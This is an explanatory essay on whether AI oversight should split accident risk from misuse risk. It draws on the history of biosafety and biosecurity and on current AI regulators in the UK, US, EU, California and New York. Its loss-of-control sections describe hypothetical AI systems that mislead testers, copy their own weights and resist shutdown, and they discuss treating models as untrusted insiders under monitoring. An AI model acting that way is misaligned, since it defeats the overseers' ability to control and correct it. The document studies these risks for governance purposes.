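# Should AI governance separate accident risk from malicious-actor risk institutionally?

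## Accident risk, misuse risk and what it means to separate them

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions through which governments, companies and international bodies try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with two kinds of risk. Accident risk is the risk of serious harm that nobody responsible for the technology intended. Misuse risk, or malicious-actor risk, is the risk that a person or group deliberately uses the technology to cause harm. Governments building AI oversight have to decide whether one body should deal with both or whether each needs its own. The same choice has arisen in biology since the 1970s, because a laboratory that keeps a dangerous germ can release it by accident, and a murderer can also obtain it there.

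Suppose a technician drawing blood from an infected monkey pricks a finger through the glove and is in hospital a week later. That is an accident, even if the technician was tired or had skipped a step in the protocol, because carelessness is not a wish to harm anyone. If a colleague with a key to the freezer takes home a vial of the virus, meaning to release it, that is misuse, even though the virus, the freezer and the building are the same.

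The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that misuse can come from people who do legitimate laboratory work. The letters killed five people and injured 17, according to *The 2008 Meeting of Experts* (2008), a bulletin that the BioWeapons Prevention Project issued during treaty talks in Geneva. By then the FBI's sole suspect was Bruce Ivins, a civilian researcher in a US Army laboratory. The bulletin also notes that training more scientists to defend against germ attacks improves a country's ability to respond to one, but increases the number of people who know how to carry one out.

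*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives a hypothetical example of each risk. In the accident, an AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. In the misuse example, a hacker gets an AI system's help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Either could black out the same city, but the remedies differ. For accidents like this one, the paper recommends testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on what the agent is about to do. For misuse, it recommends models that refuse harmful requests, monitoring of users, access for vetted people only, and protection against theft of the model.

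The argument for treating accident and misuse risk differently starts from the fact that an attacker, unlike random noise, can adapt to a defence. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes it from what he receives, and a mismatch shows that noise has corrupted the text. The checksum gives no protection against an attacker, Eve, who can rewrite the message and attach a new checksum that matches. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key *k*, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot produce without the key.

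Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Misuse risk is wider than security in that sense, because a user can ask a chatbot for help with a poison, and get it, without attacking the system.

### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biologists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety covers the practices and rules that prevent accidental infection or release of dangerous organisms, such as gloves, sealed cabinets and safe ways of handling needles. Biosecurity covers those that prevent theft, diversion or deliberate release of the organisms, and misuse of knowledge about them, such as locks, background checks and control over sensitive data. Australia summarized the difference as "biosafety protects people from dangerous germs, while biosecurity protects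 germs from dangerous people" at a 2008 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, according to UN Geneva's *Biological Weapons Convention Expert Meeting Concludes* (2008).

The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats accident risk and misuse risk as inseparable. It places safeguards on a spectrum, with protective equipment towards one end, information security and staff reliability towards the other, and a wide middle that includes access restriction, training and incident reporting. Its glossary doesn't divide neatly by motive either. An accident can be a negligent act that results in a theft, so forgetting to lock a freezer can count as an accident even if someone then deliberately steals from it. Misuse is defined as use that departs from protocols, agreements or treaties, with no mention of malice, and biosecurity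 has to prevent accidental loss as well as theft.

Individual measures can also reduce both accident and misuse risk. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gives examples. Tracking dangerous materials mainly guards against diversion, but it also keeps untrained people away from them. Reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, mainly prevents accidents, but it also reveals work done outside the rules. Some of that work comes from hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, whose intent GovAI describes as benign or ambiguous.

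Several languages do not distinguish biosafety from biosecurity, which BWPP reported was part of the reason delegates had trouble agreeing on definitions in 2008. The thesaurus entry *Biosafety*, from the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, translates the term into French as *biosécurité*. *Biosecurity*, on the UN's environmental-law portal, InforMEA, gives the same French word, though its definitions focus more on farming and invasive species. The overlap arises mostly because everyday words such as German *Sicherheit* and Russian *bezopasnost* cover both safety and security, so compounds that add "biological" are equally broad. Spanish has a second word, *biocustodia*, beside *bioseguridad*. Chinese can also separate the two. China's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2008), a working paper for the treaty meeting, uses *shengwu anquan* for biosafety and *shengwu anbao* for biosecurity, and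 its Chinese text describes the concepts as overlapping as well as distinct. A country with one word for both can still set up separate offices, but an international survey that asks about *biosécurité* may collect answers about two different things.

### Where loss of control sits

Loss of control means an AI system acting against the wishes of its developers and users in ways they cannot readily stop. An AI system with a goal that nobody meant to give it might mislead its testers, copy itself to another machine or resist shutdown, because those steps help it reach the goal. This has no good counterpart in the laboratory, since a virus does not plan its escape. Loss of control is an accident in the sense that nobody intended it, but the system's behavior looks more like an insider attack.

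Published classifications make the same distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. It also acknowledges that someone might direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be better. In that case, the same outcome would count as misuse.

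Shah and colleagues sort risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, because they argue that the remedy depends on it. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, their term for a system that knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, the adversary is the AI. They put active loss of control in this category. A mistake such as the blackout has no adversary. Their second line of defence against misalignment, for when training has failed to produce a well-behaved model, comes largely from computer security. It treats the system as an untrusted insider, the kind of threat the FBI believed it had found in the anthrax case, by restricting what the system can reach and monitoring what it does.

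The distinction between a mistake and misalignment therefore depends heavily on the word "knowingly". Shah and colleagues extend it to include learned biases and cases where training has left the system with a wrong belief about which actions are good. An investigator looking into a blackout could struggle to establish whether the grid agent "knew" in this sense, and so which category the event belongs to. Shah and colleagues also don't claim that their areas are mutually exclusive. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse.

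In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue that analysts should keep the frameworks for loss of control and misuse separate. Loss of control arises within the system while misuse comes from outside, so they need different mitigations. The paper calls loss of control unintentional, but only in the sense that humans don't intend it, and the word doesn't describe the AI. Yet it grants that a system beyond control could enable weapons production or cyberattacks, and adds that tests of some abilities, such as persuasion and autonomous replication, are relevant to both kinds of threat. Two separate bodies would therefore want many of the same test results.

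The workload of an office responsible for loss of control would depend on how the term is defined. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two definitions. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control begins when humans can no longer reliably direct a system, which could plausibly include products already on sale. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and the *Playbook* considered it implausible that any product then on the market would qualify. An office using the EU definition might have a steady flow of cases, while one using the narrower definition would do something closer to contingency planning.

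Accident risk is defined by what people intended, so loss of control counts as an accident unless somebody deliberately caused it. But many of the defences against it come from security work, so a body set up to handle accidents and one set up to handle misuse could each reasonably claim responsibility for it.

### The levels at which oversight can split

People who agree that accident and misuse oversight should be "separate" may have different arrangements in mind, because at least five things can be joined or split.

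| Level | Joined | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | One statute covers accidents and misuse | Each has its own statute, or one has a statute and the other only guidance |
| Agencies | One regulator answers for both | A safety regulator and a security agency |
| Staff and budgets | The same inspectors, paid from one budget | Different specialists, each group with protected funds |
| Incident channels | One office receives every report | Accidents go to a safety office, suspected attacks to police or intelligence services |
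| Secrecy rules | One rule decides who may read a report | Accident findings are public, details of attacks are secret |

Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) shows that US oversight of biology combines accident and misuse risk in some respects and separates them in others. The NIH Guidelines, which govern work with engineered genetic material, address only biosafety and apply to institutions through their research funding. The rules on select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a government list that only registered laboratories and cleared people may hold, address both biosafety and biosecurity. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture run the select agent programme, and they divide responsibility broadly by whether an agent threatens people or threatens animals and crops. A spill and a theft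 of the same agent fall under the same programme.

A single laboratory may still combine biosafety and biosecurity. WHO allows one officer to handle both, and it also assigns biosecurity issues to the institutional biosafety committee, the local group that reviews risky experiments. A virologist might therefore have to follow a biosafety-only rule because of a grant and a joint rule because of the pathogens stored in the lab, while answering to one committee for both biosafety and biosecurity.

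Separating the laws on accident and misuse risk can also leave one risk covered by enforceable penalties and the other only by guidance. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law sets enforceable penalties for laboratory biosafety and biosecurity violations outside the select agent programme, and federal policies and guidance generally do not apply to privately funded research.

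Incident channels and secrecy rules are easier to change without reorganizing the agencies. GovAI proposes a central registry for incidents and near misses involving both AI and biology, which would combine reporting but leave existing regulators in place. A shared registry would still need a rule about who may read it because, as Lin and colleagues describe, the openness that helps engineers find faults can also show attackers where a system is weak. Existing AI bodies also differ in scope. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while Uuk and colleagues describe its US counterpart as focusing mainly on weapons and cybersecurity.

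### Four positions and three questions of fact

Advocates of separate institutions hold that accidents and attacks need different expertise, rules and disclosure practices. Supporters of a single authority for both reply that each involves the same people, materials and precautions, and that a boundary between agencies leaves gaps. Some critics think intent is the wrong dividing line, partly because of structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition rather than from a single error or attacker. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* lists structural risk alongside accident and misuse. The remaining position favours linked authorities, which are separate bodies that the law requires to share information or review each other's decisions at set points.

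The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much secrecy a public regulator should tolerate, but it also depends on three questions of fact. Can anyone sort risks by intent early enough to decide which office should handle them? Do security rules make people less willing to report accidents? How much does each arrangement cost, and does security spending displace any accident prevention?

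## How biology came to have different rules for accidents and for weapons

In the 1950s, many of the leading American experts on preventing anthrax infection worked for a military programme that produced anthrax. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the group that became the American Biological Safety Association held its first, unofficial meeting in 1955 at Fort Detrick, the Army's germ-weapons centre in Maryland. The audience was military and the meeting included secret sessions. The group began holding open sessions in 1957. By the mid-1960s, civilian agencies were also sending people, including the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

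After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, preventing accidents and preventing germ warfare became largely the work of different people. By the end of 2002, three sets of rules applied in the United States: the NIH Guidelines for accidents, the Biological Weapons Convention for weapons, and the select agent rules for possession of particular pathogens. The Congressional Research Service notes that many US policies on laboratory safety and security were responses to specific events, and those events help explain the gaps in the three sets of rules.

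### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object that if the virus could also cause cancer in people, putting its DNA in a gut bacterium was risky. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but after talking to colleagues he dropped the experiment a few months later, as Cobb recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025). In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Researchers everywhere observed the halt, according to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995).

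About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether work on recombinant DNA could resume. They agreed that most of it could, provided that scientists built containment into the design of each experiment and matched its strength to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out, and filtered or incinerated the exhaust air. The statement also recommended biological containment, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It deferred a few kinds of experiment, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and of genes for toxins.

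All of these measures guard against escape. In the opening remarks, David Baltimore, one of the organizers, had ruled out any discussion of weapons. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group disagreed. In its report, the group called military applications perhaps the greatest potential hazard of altered microbes and asked for an international treaty against making them. It wanted this included in the conference's final declaration. Cobb, drawing on the historian Susan Wright's study of the tapes, describes participants in the last session trying repeatedly to add a statement that some experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances. Baltimore replied that the organizers had deliberately left out the working group's text because participants disagreed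 about whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry.

Berg found a compromise, and the meeting adopted a sentence stating that a class of experiments should not go ahead with any containment then available. The published statement is much the same. The working group had objected to the purpose of the work, but the compromise concerned only the equipment, so a better laboratory would satisfy it without addressing the group's objection.

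Berg and Singer, both organizers, later wrote that the meeting had deliberately left out the ethics and law of genetic engineering, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative. They gave no reason for leaving out weapons. Calling weapons speculative would have been a poor reason because, as Cobb notes, the Soviet Union had already started FERMENT, a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) reports that one of them said at the close that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

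Lack of time is a better defence. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later in 1975, describes a final morning of disputes over wording and containment levels. The decisive vote came after the first lunch bell had rung, and about four people voted against. A debate about military research might well have prevented the agreement on accidents. The next day, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

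The narrow agenda left the biologists poorly informed about weapons control. Shortly after Asilomar, Baltimore said at another meeting that a treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea. An official from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency phoned to explain that the 1972 convention already covered the development of new biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons and helped persuade the Nixon administration to give them up, could have explained this at Asilomar. Cobb found no sign in Meselson's or Berg's papers that anyone had considered inviting him. The organizers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 did put biosecurity and bioweapons on the agenda, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

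NIH issued its Guidelines in 1976. Members of Congress, states and towns had drafted bills to regulate the research, but, as Berg and Singer put it, scientists avoided restrictive national legislation. NIH therefore enforces the Guidelines through its grants. Under the April 2024 version, an institution that takes NIH money for recombinant or synthetic DNA research must follow the Guidelines in all such research, including projects NIH doesn't fund. If it doesn't, NIH can suspend, limit or end the funding, or require its prior approval for the institution's projects. Britain instead gave statutory authority over the research to its workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

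Most decisions fall to the institutional biosafety committee. Suppose a university scientist wants to add a gene to a virus. She starts from the virus's Risk Group, which runs from 1, for agents that don't cause disease in healthy adults, to 4, for agents likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. She then considers what the new gene might do and how she will handle the virus, since growing it in large volumes or injecting it into animals can call for more protection than keeping it in a dish. The committee reviews her assessment, facilities, procedures and staff training, and approves a containment level. A few kinds of experiment also need NIH approval. The Guidelines describe risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process", so two committees can reach different answers about similar work. The committee does not check the scientist's background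 as part of this review, so somebody who planned to steal the virus could pass it with a well-designed experiment.

Funding conditions have been easier to revise than a statute would have been. NIH loosened the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer recommend the same approach for other hazards, starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence comes in. They helped design the system and are not neutral judges of it, but they could point to millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. But funding conditions don't bind anyone who doesn't want the money. Private companies have followed the Guidelines voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), and a few places, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote them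 into local law.

NIH now proposes to replace the Guidelines. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued for the change in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (2025), saying that some risks have nothing to do with engineered DNA and that some engineering has become so routine that it may no longer need the oversight it gets. NIH's draft, published in an August 2026 *Request for Comment*, would cover laboratory research with "biohazards". These include natural bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, and toxins and prions. The current Guidelines don't apply to a laboratory growing ordinary tuberculosis bacteria until somebody modifies the bacteria. Under the draft, the laboratory would need its committee's approval from the start.

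The draft would also cover more institutions. Any NIH funding would bring an institution's biomedical research under the policy, whereas today the funding has to be for recombinant or synthetic DNA work. But the draft would no longer cover genetically modified plants, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), and it would let a single committee member approve some lower-risk projects that now need the full committee.

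Security is a minor part of the draft. The committee would need the expertise to decide on biosecurity measures "when appropriate", and NIH asked the public for ideas on biosecurity challenges. The policy would still be enforced through grants. Public comments closed on 19 October 2026. The current Guidelines stay in force until NIH finishes the new policy, which would take effect six months after publication.

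### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents in war.

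Under the treaty, whether someone may keep an organism depends on the purpose and the quantity, not on a list of forbidden organisms. A company may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government that keeps the same strain by the tonne, with no medical programme that could use so much, is in breach. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, and it doesn't go out of date. A list drawn up in 1972 would have missed every organism that scientists later engineered. At their first review conference in 1980, members needed only to confirm that the existing words covered weapons made with recombinant DNA.

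The disadvantage is that purpose is hard to see. A steel tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, so an inspector who finds one learns little about what its owner intends. Imperiale and Casadevall give this as part of the reason the treaty has no verification provisions, and contrast biological programmes with nuclear ones, which are easier to identify. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

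A member that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. Members also agree to exchange information about their laboratories every year, though many don't send any. The treaty's permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which members created in 2006 with three posts and expanded to four in 2022. By comparison, the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban has about 500 staff, including its own inspectors.

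Imperiale and Casadevall see the record as encouraging, because in 50 years nobody has documented one state attacking another with a biological agent. That is some evidence that the treaty works, although armies may also have avoided germ weapons because they are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that uses them. The lack of documented attacks also doesn't show that countries complied with the treaty, and one of the countries that had sponsored it seriously violated it.

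### Sverdlovsk, 1979

An accident gave the outside world its first strong evidence of the Soviet programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the convention and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The KGB confiscated hospital files, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples, which later showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

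The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in March 1980, during the review conference in Geneva, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The treaty gave the United States no right to inspect the site. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led a team that worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most were in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line.

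The leak that infected the city was an accident, but it happened inside a programme whose purpose was misuse. American-style biosafety rules would not have helped much, because they rely on institutions to report their problems to a funder, and a secret weapons plant can't do that. The convention prohibited the programme but contained nothing about air filters or protective clothing. A similar leak from a genuine vaccine factory would not have broken the convention.

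Sverdlovsk is some evidence for keeping accident and weapons investigators in close contact, because the pathology supported the suspicion of a leak, and the leak supported the suspicion of a weapons programme. The evidence is limited, though. Foreign governments suspected the truth within a year, but Soviet secrecy and the lack of any right to inspect delayed them in confirming it. A single international body for accidents and weapons would have faced the same obstacles.

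Members are still trying to strengthen the treaty. In December 2022 they set up a working group that they hoped would finish by the end of 2025, but it was still meeting in Geneva in December 2026. On 7 December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, no permanent body to assess new science and no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel.

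### The select agent rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit that supplies microbes to laboratories. The supplier sent them, but its staff became suspicious when Harris called to complain about slow delivery, and the authorities recovered the vials.

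Prosecutors then found that owning plague was legal. Congress had passed a law in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, which made it a crime to possess a germ for use as a weapon. But prosecutors would have had to prove that Harris intended that use, and he claimed to be doing defensive research. He eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud over the false statements in his order. A rule based on purpose can work tolerably well against a government with tonnes of anthrax, but it was close to useless against one man with three vials until he did something with them.

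Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From 1997 a laboratory had to register with the CDC before it sent or received anything on the list. The rule covered mail orders, but a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to tell anyone.

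The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 exposed that gap. Scientists soon identified the spores as the Ames strain, which laboratories had shared among themselves for years. The government had no complete register of who held it, so the FBI had to collect samples from laboratories and compare them. It eventually traced the spores to a flask that Bruce Ivins was in charge of at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove it by itself.

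Congress passed new laws long before anyone had identified a culprit. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could reasonably justify. This test is close to the one in Article I, but it applies to individuals. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that someone like Harris wanted a weapon. The act also barred certain people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, from handling select agents. In June 2002 the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act extended the select agent rules, which had covered transfers, to possession and use. The CDC now runs the Department of Health and Human Services' side of the programme.

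A laboratory must register before it can work with a select agent. It names a responsible official, lists the agents, rooms and people involved, and describes the work. Registration lasts up to three years. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2022 the programme's register included 187 organisations with laboratories at biosafety level 3 and eight at level 4, the highest. Some of these were hospital or public health laboratories that diagnose disease and do no research.

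The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the agents against criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and repeats the check at least every three years. This would stop a convicted felon, but probably not someone like Ivins, who had no criminal record and had worked with anthrax for decades. Since 2012, laboratories holding the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola virus, have also had to assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and watch for signs of trouble afterwards. Government inspectors visit before a laboratory registers and when it renews its registration, and can make unannounced visits in between.

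Each laboratory must also write three plans, review them every year and practise them in drills:

- The security plan covers locks, access, inventories and computer systems, and starts from an assessment of the threats to that particular site.
- The biosafety plan covers containment, protective equipment and safe procedures. The rules point laboratories to the standard US biosafety manual, which the CDC and NIH publish as guidance.
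- The incident response plan covers theft, loss and release, along with fires, floods, power failures and bomb threats.

A laboratory handles a torn glove under its biosafety plan and a forced lock under its security plan. A missing vial falls under the incident response plan, even before anyone knows whether a colleague miscounted or a thief took it. The laboratory can lose its registration for a serious failure under any of these plans. The select agent programme thus covers both accident risk and misuse risk under one law, one registration and one inspection system, while laboratories plan for safety and security separately. The programme has lasted for more than two decades, which is some evidence that a single programme can handle both risks, though not that it handles them equally well.

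It joins them only for the several dozen agents on its list. The virus that causes Covid-19 has never been on the list, though certain laboratory-made hybrids of that virus and the earlier SARS virus are. Officials must review the list every two years, and a newly discovered or designed organism can remain off it until they add it. A list is much easier to enforce than a test of purpose, because an inspector can count vials, but unlike Article I, it needs continual updating.

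### The same laboratory under different rules

The NIH Guidelines cover work with engineered DNA, the Convention covers work with a hostile purpose, and the select agent rules cover agents on a list. None of these regimes was built solely around the distinction between accidents and attacks. If an NIH-funded university adds a fluorescent marker gene to plague bacteria, its biosafety committee reviews the work because it alters the bacteria's DNA, and the FBI checks the staff because plague is a select agent. If a private company with no federal money grows the ordinary Covid-19 virus, neither happens. General workplace-safety law and the ban on weapons still apply, and the draft NIH policy would not change that.

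| | NIH Guidelines | Biological Weapons Convention | Select agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event behind them | Alarm over engineered microbes, leading to Asilomar in 1975 | State germ-weapons programmes and the US renunciation of 1969 | Mail-order plague in 1995, anthrax letters in 2001 |
| What triggers them | Engineered DNA or RNA at an institution with NIH funding for such work | A hostile purpose, with any organism | Having, using or transferring a listed agent |
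| Legal force | Condition of funding | Treaty between states, which must ban the same conduct at home | Federal law and regulations |
| Enforcer | Local biosafety committees and NIH | No inspectorate; members can complain to the UN Security Council | CDC and Department of Agriculture, with FBI checks |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of grants, or prior approval of projects | None fixed in the treaty; prison under national laws | Loss of registration, fines, prison |
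| Main gaps | Unmodified pathogens, laboratories without NIH money, theft and misuse | Verification, and accidents in peaceful laboratories | Every organism that is not on the list |

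## Who oversees AI accidents and AI misuse today

AI oversight is much younger than the biological rules, and most of it treats misuse and loss of control as one subject. Ordinary accidents often fall outside it. Three hypothetical events help show the limits of each regime. In the first, a case of misuse, a thief copies the weights of an advanced model from its developer's servers. In the second, a case of loss of control, the model copies its own weights to an outside machine against the developer's wishes. In the third, an accident without an adversary, an AI agent built on the model overloads a power line by mistake, and 60 people die in the blackout.

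### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test whether models can help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They also test for abilities that would matter if people lost control of a model, such as evading monitoring, so one organisation studies both misuse and accident risk.

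The institute has no statutory powers, however, so it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or impose a fine. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, give it access voluntarily. No British law requires a developer to tell the institute about the theft, the self-copying or the blackout. If the thief also took customers' personal data, the developer would have to inform the data-protection regulator, as any other business would.

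The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on voluntary agreements, and it too dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Uuk and colleagues found that it works mainly on weapons and cybersecurity, so it covers misuse better than loss of control.

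The White House has gone further than Congress. By early June 2026 President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call (2026), which described them as cyber reviews. By December the White House had also given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports. It describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Congress has not written any of this into law, so a later president could drop it without a vote.

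Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to him and to the White House science office asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-driven cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. If the task force takes on both, accident prevention will depend partly on an official who usually deals with foreign adversaries.

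### The EU AI Office

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees their compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

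A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for providers to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act binds companies that don't sign. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, and it requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

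Weapons and cyber offence are mostly misuse risks. Manipulation could be either misuse or an accident, because a campaign might use a model to deceive voters, or training might make a model manipulative without anyone intending it. The provider covers all these risks in one framework document and sends the EU AI Office a report on each model.

Providers also send incident reports to the AI Office, and the deadline depends on the type of harm. A provider has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft and the self-copying would both have the five-day deadline, because the code counts the removal of a model's weights as a breach whether a thief or the model itself removes them. The provider would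 have ten days to report the blackout after learning that its model was involved, or two if the damage to the grid was irreversible.

This is the closest to a single authority of the arrangements now in force. But national regulators still supervise most AI products, such as software in medical devices, and the police would still have to catch the thief.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts misuse and loss of control into one legal category, "catastrophic risk". The term covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

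In California, large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. They also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents". A developer normally has 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let the state block a model's release.

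Accidents and misuse therefore share a reporting channel in California, but it is narrow. The theft of weights and a loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they lead to death or injury, so the developer would not have to report the theft or the self-copying if nobody was hurt. However, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if it causes no harm.

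The blackout is harder to classify. It killed more than 50 people, but it probably doesn't fit the definition of catastrophic risk, because the agent didn't help with a weapon, commit anything resembling a crime or evade control. The developer would have to report it only if the mistake itself counted as a loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier-model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

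A developer that operates in all three states could have to report one theft to several offices, but each state would treat misuse and loss of control together. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three bills before Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI. The oldest is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It grew out of a discussion draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan released in June. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license outside auditors.

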